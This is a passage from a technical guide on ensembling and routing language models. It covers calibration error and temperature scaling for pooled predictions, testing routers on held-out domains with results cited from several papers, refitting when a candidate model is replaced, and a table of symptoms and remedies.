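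In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, using the answer from the most confident of three models took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as running the best one alone. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 8 to 11 points.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, the user groups predictions by the probability given to the top answer and compares the average probability in each group with the share of those answers that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. It should appear alongside log loss, because a model that always states the overall frequency of each answer is well calibrated but doesn't help with individual queries.

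Pooling calibrated models can produce an uncalibrated combination. Suppose two models rely on independent clues, the two possible answers are equally common, and both models give the same answer a probability of 0.8. Taken together, the clues give that answer a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, but a linear pool still gives 0.8. Temperature scaling can correct this by raising the pooled probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. The power is fitted on the fitting part of the data, after the models are combined.

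Calibration matters even more if a gate uses the models' confidence. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, the eight models' calibration errors on MMLU ranged from 0.25 to 0.46. Temperature scaling appeared to raise the accuracy of using the most confident model's answer by 1.7 to 4.0 points across the four datasets. But the paper reports that rounding confidences to four decimals created many ties at 1.0 and lowered accuracy, and its table seems to use the rounded results for the unscaled models. Without rounding, the gain on three of the datasets shrinks to 1 point or less. Storing log probabilities at full precision avoids these ties.

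### Testing on new domains

A random split tests the rules only on familiar kinds of queries. To test them on new kinds, the user leaves out a whole domain, refits everything on the rest and measures the loss on that domain. The user repeats this for each domain, and must also choose the best single model and all the gate's settings using only the remaining domains.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) compares a nearest-neighbour router with the best single model on two collections of routing data. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes. The router, which matched queries by meaning, scored 0.6615 and 0.7529, slightly below the best single model's 0.6618 and 0.7575. On average, about 80% of a new query's neighbours came from a single familiar dataset, which was rarely the one that best predicted how the models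 would perform.

Replacing the embedding with the internal state of a language model that had processed the query raised the router's scores to 0.7007 and 0.7731. This state was better at matching queries with the same answer format, such as multiple choice. However, when Torti and colleagues ignored cost, no router beat the best single model on new domains, so any benefit there came from saving money.

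Other papers report similar results. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), RouterDC averaged 44.6 on three unseen tasks and GraphRouter averaged 52.5, while always using the largest model averaged 64.5. The paper's own router averaged 66.1. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also found lower accuracy on unseen datasets and describes whole unseen domains as harder still.

Constant weights can also fail, for example when the proportion of each outcome changes. Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.2 on healthy patients and 1.5 on sick ones, while another has average losses of 0.35 and 0.6. If 10% of patients are sick, the first set is better, with an overall loss of 0.33 against 0.375. If half are sick, it is much worse, at 0.85 against 0.475. The user can compute these figures from the stored predictions, as long as patients within each group stay similar.

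*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) chooses constant weights with this risk in mind. The user sets an acceptable loss for the current mix, and the method finds the weights whose worst-case loss rises most slowly as the mix changes. It outperformed several other robust methods on four text datasets, under changes in the mix of answers, in the groups represented and over time. None of these studies tested posterior weights on new domains.

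### Replacing a candidate

When a developer updates a model, even under the same name, it becomes a new candidate. The user must first repeat the overlap check, since a newer model may have trained on queries that were new to the old one. The new model then runs on the stored queries, and the remaining work depends on the rule:

- Posterior weights need only the new model's total log probability. The ratios between the other models' weights stay the same.
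- Stacking needs a new fit of all the weights, because the new model may make another one redundant.
- A soft gate needs refitting for the same reason, though training can start from the old gate.
- A hard gate that estimates each model's success separately needs only an estimate for the new model. A classifier that compares all the models at once needs retraining.

Any calibration correction for the combination also needs refitting, and the final comparison needs fresh queries if earlier results influenced the choice of rule.

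Wang tried adding a new generator to a router after scoring it on only 10 to 50 prompts. Using its average score as the prediction for every prompt made the router worse than leaving the generator out, and predicting its scores from those of the existing generators helped only slightly. *Router-R1* (2025) instead gives a language-model router a written description of each new model. This improved results without retraining, but it depends on an accurate description.

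### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One posterior weight is near 1 | Normal concentration, even from a small lead; possibly a model that memorised the answers | Check for overlap, then compare with stacking on held-out queries |
| One stacked weight is near 1 | One model is best throughout, or it has seen the answers | Check for overlap; if there is none, use that model alone |
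| Equal weights do worse than the best single model | Weak candidates dilute the pool | Use stacking or remove the weak candidates |
| The gate only equals the best single model | The ranking does not depend on the query, the gate got stuck early in training, or it learned from the candidates' training data | Run the region test, then refit on fresh labels starting from the stacked weights |
| The gate only equals stacking | Its input does not reveal which model is better | Try another representation of the query, or keep stacking |
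| The gate does well on the fitting data but worse than stacking on new queries | Overfitting | Use fewer inputs, penalise departures from the stacked weights or collect more labels |
| The gain vanishes on new domains | The gate learned to recognise familiar datasets | Choose settings by leaving out domains, and use constant weights for unfamiliar queries |
| The oracle is far ahead but no router gains | Lucky answers, or differences that the query does not reveal | Choose on one set of responses and score on another; consider pooling |
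| Weights change between subsets but the loss does not | Some candidates make nearly identical predictions | Keep the weights, or drop a duplicate to save cost |
| The pool is accurate but underconfident | Averaging has flattened the probabilities | Apply temperature scaling to the pooled prediction |
| The pool's gain vanishes at equal cost | The extra calls, not the weighting, produced the gain | Use repeated answers from one model, or a hard gate |
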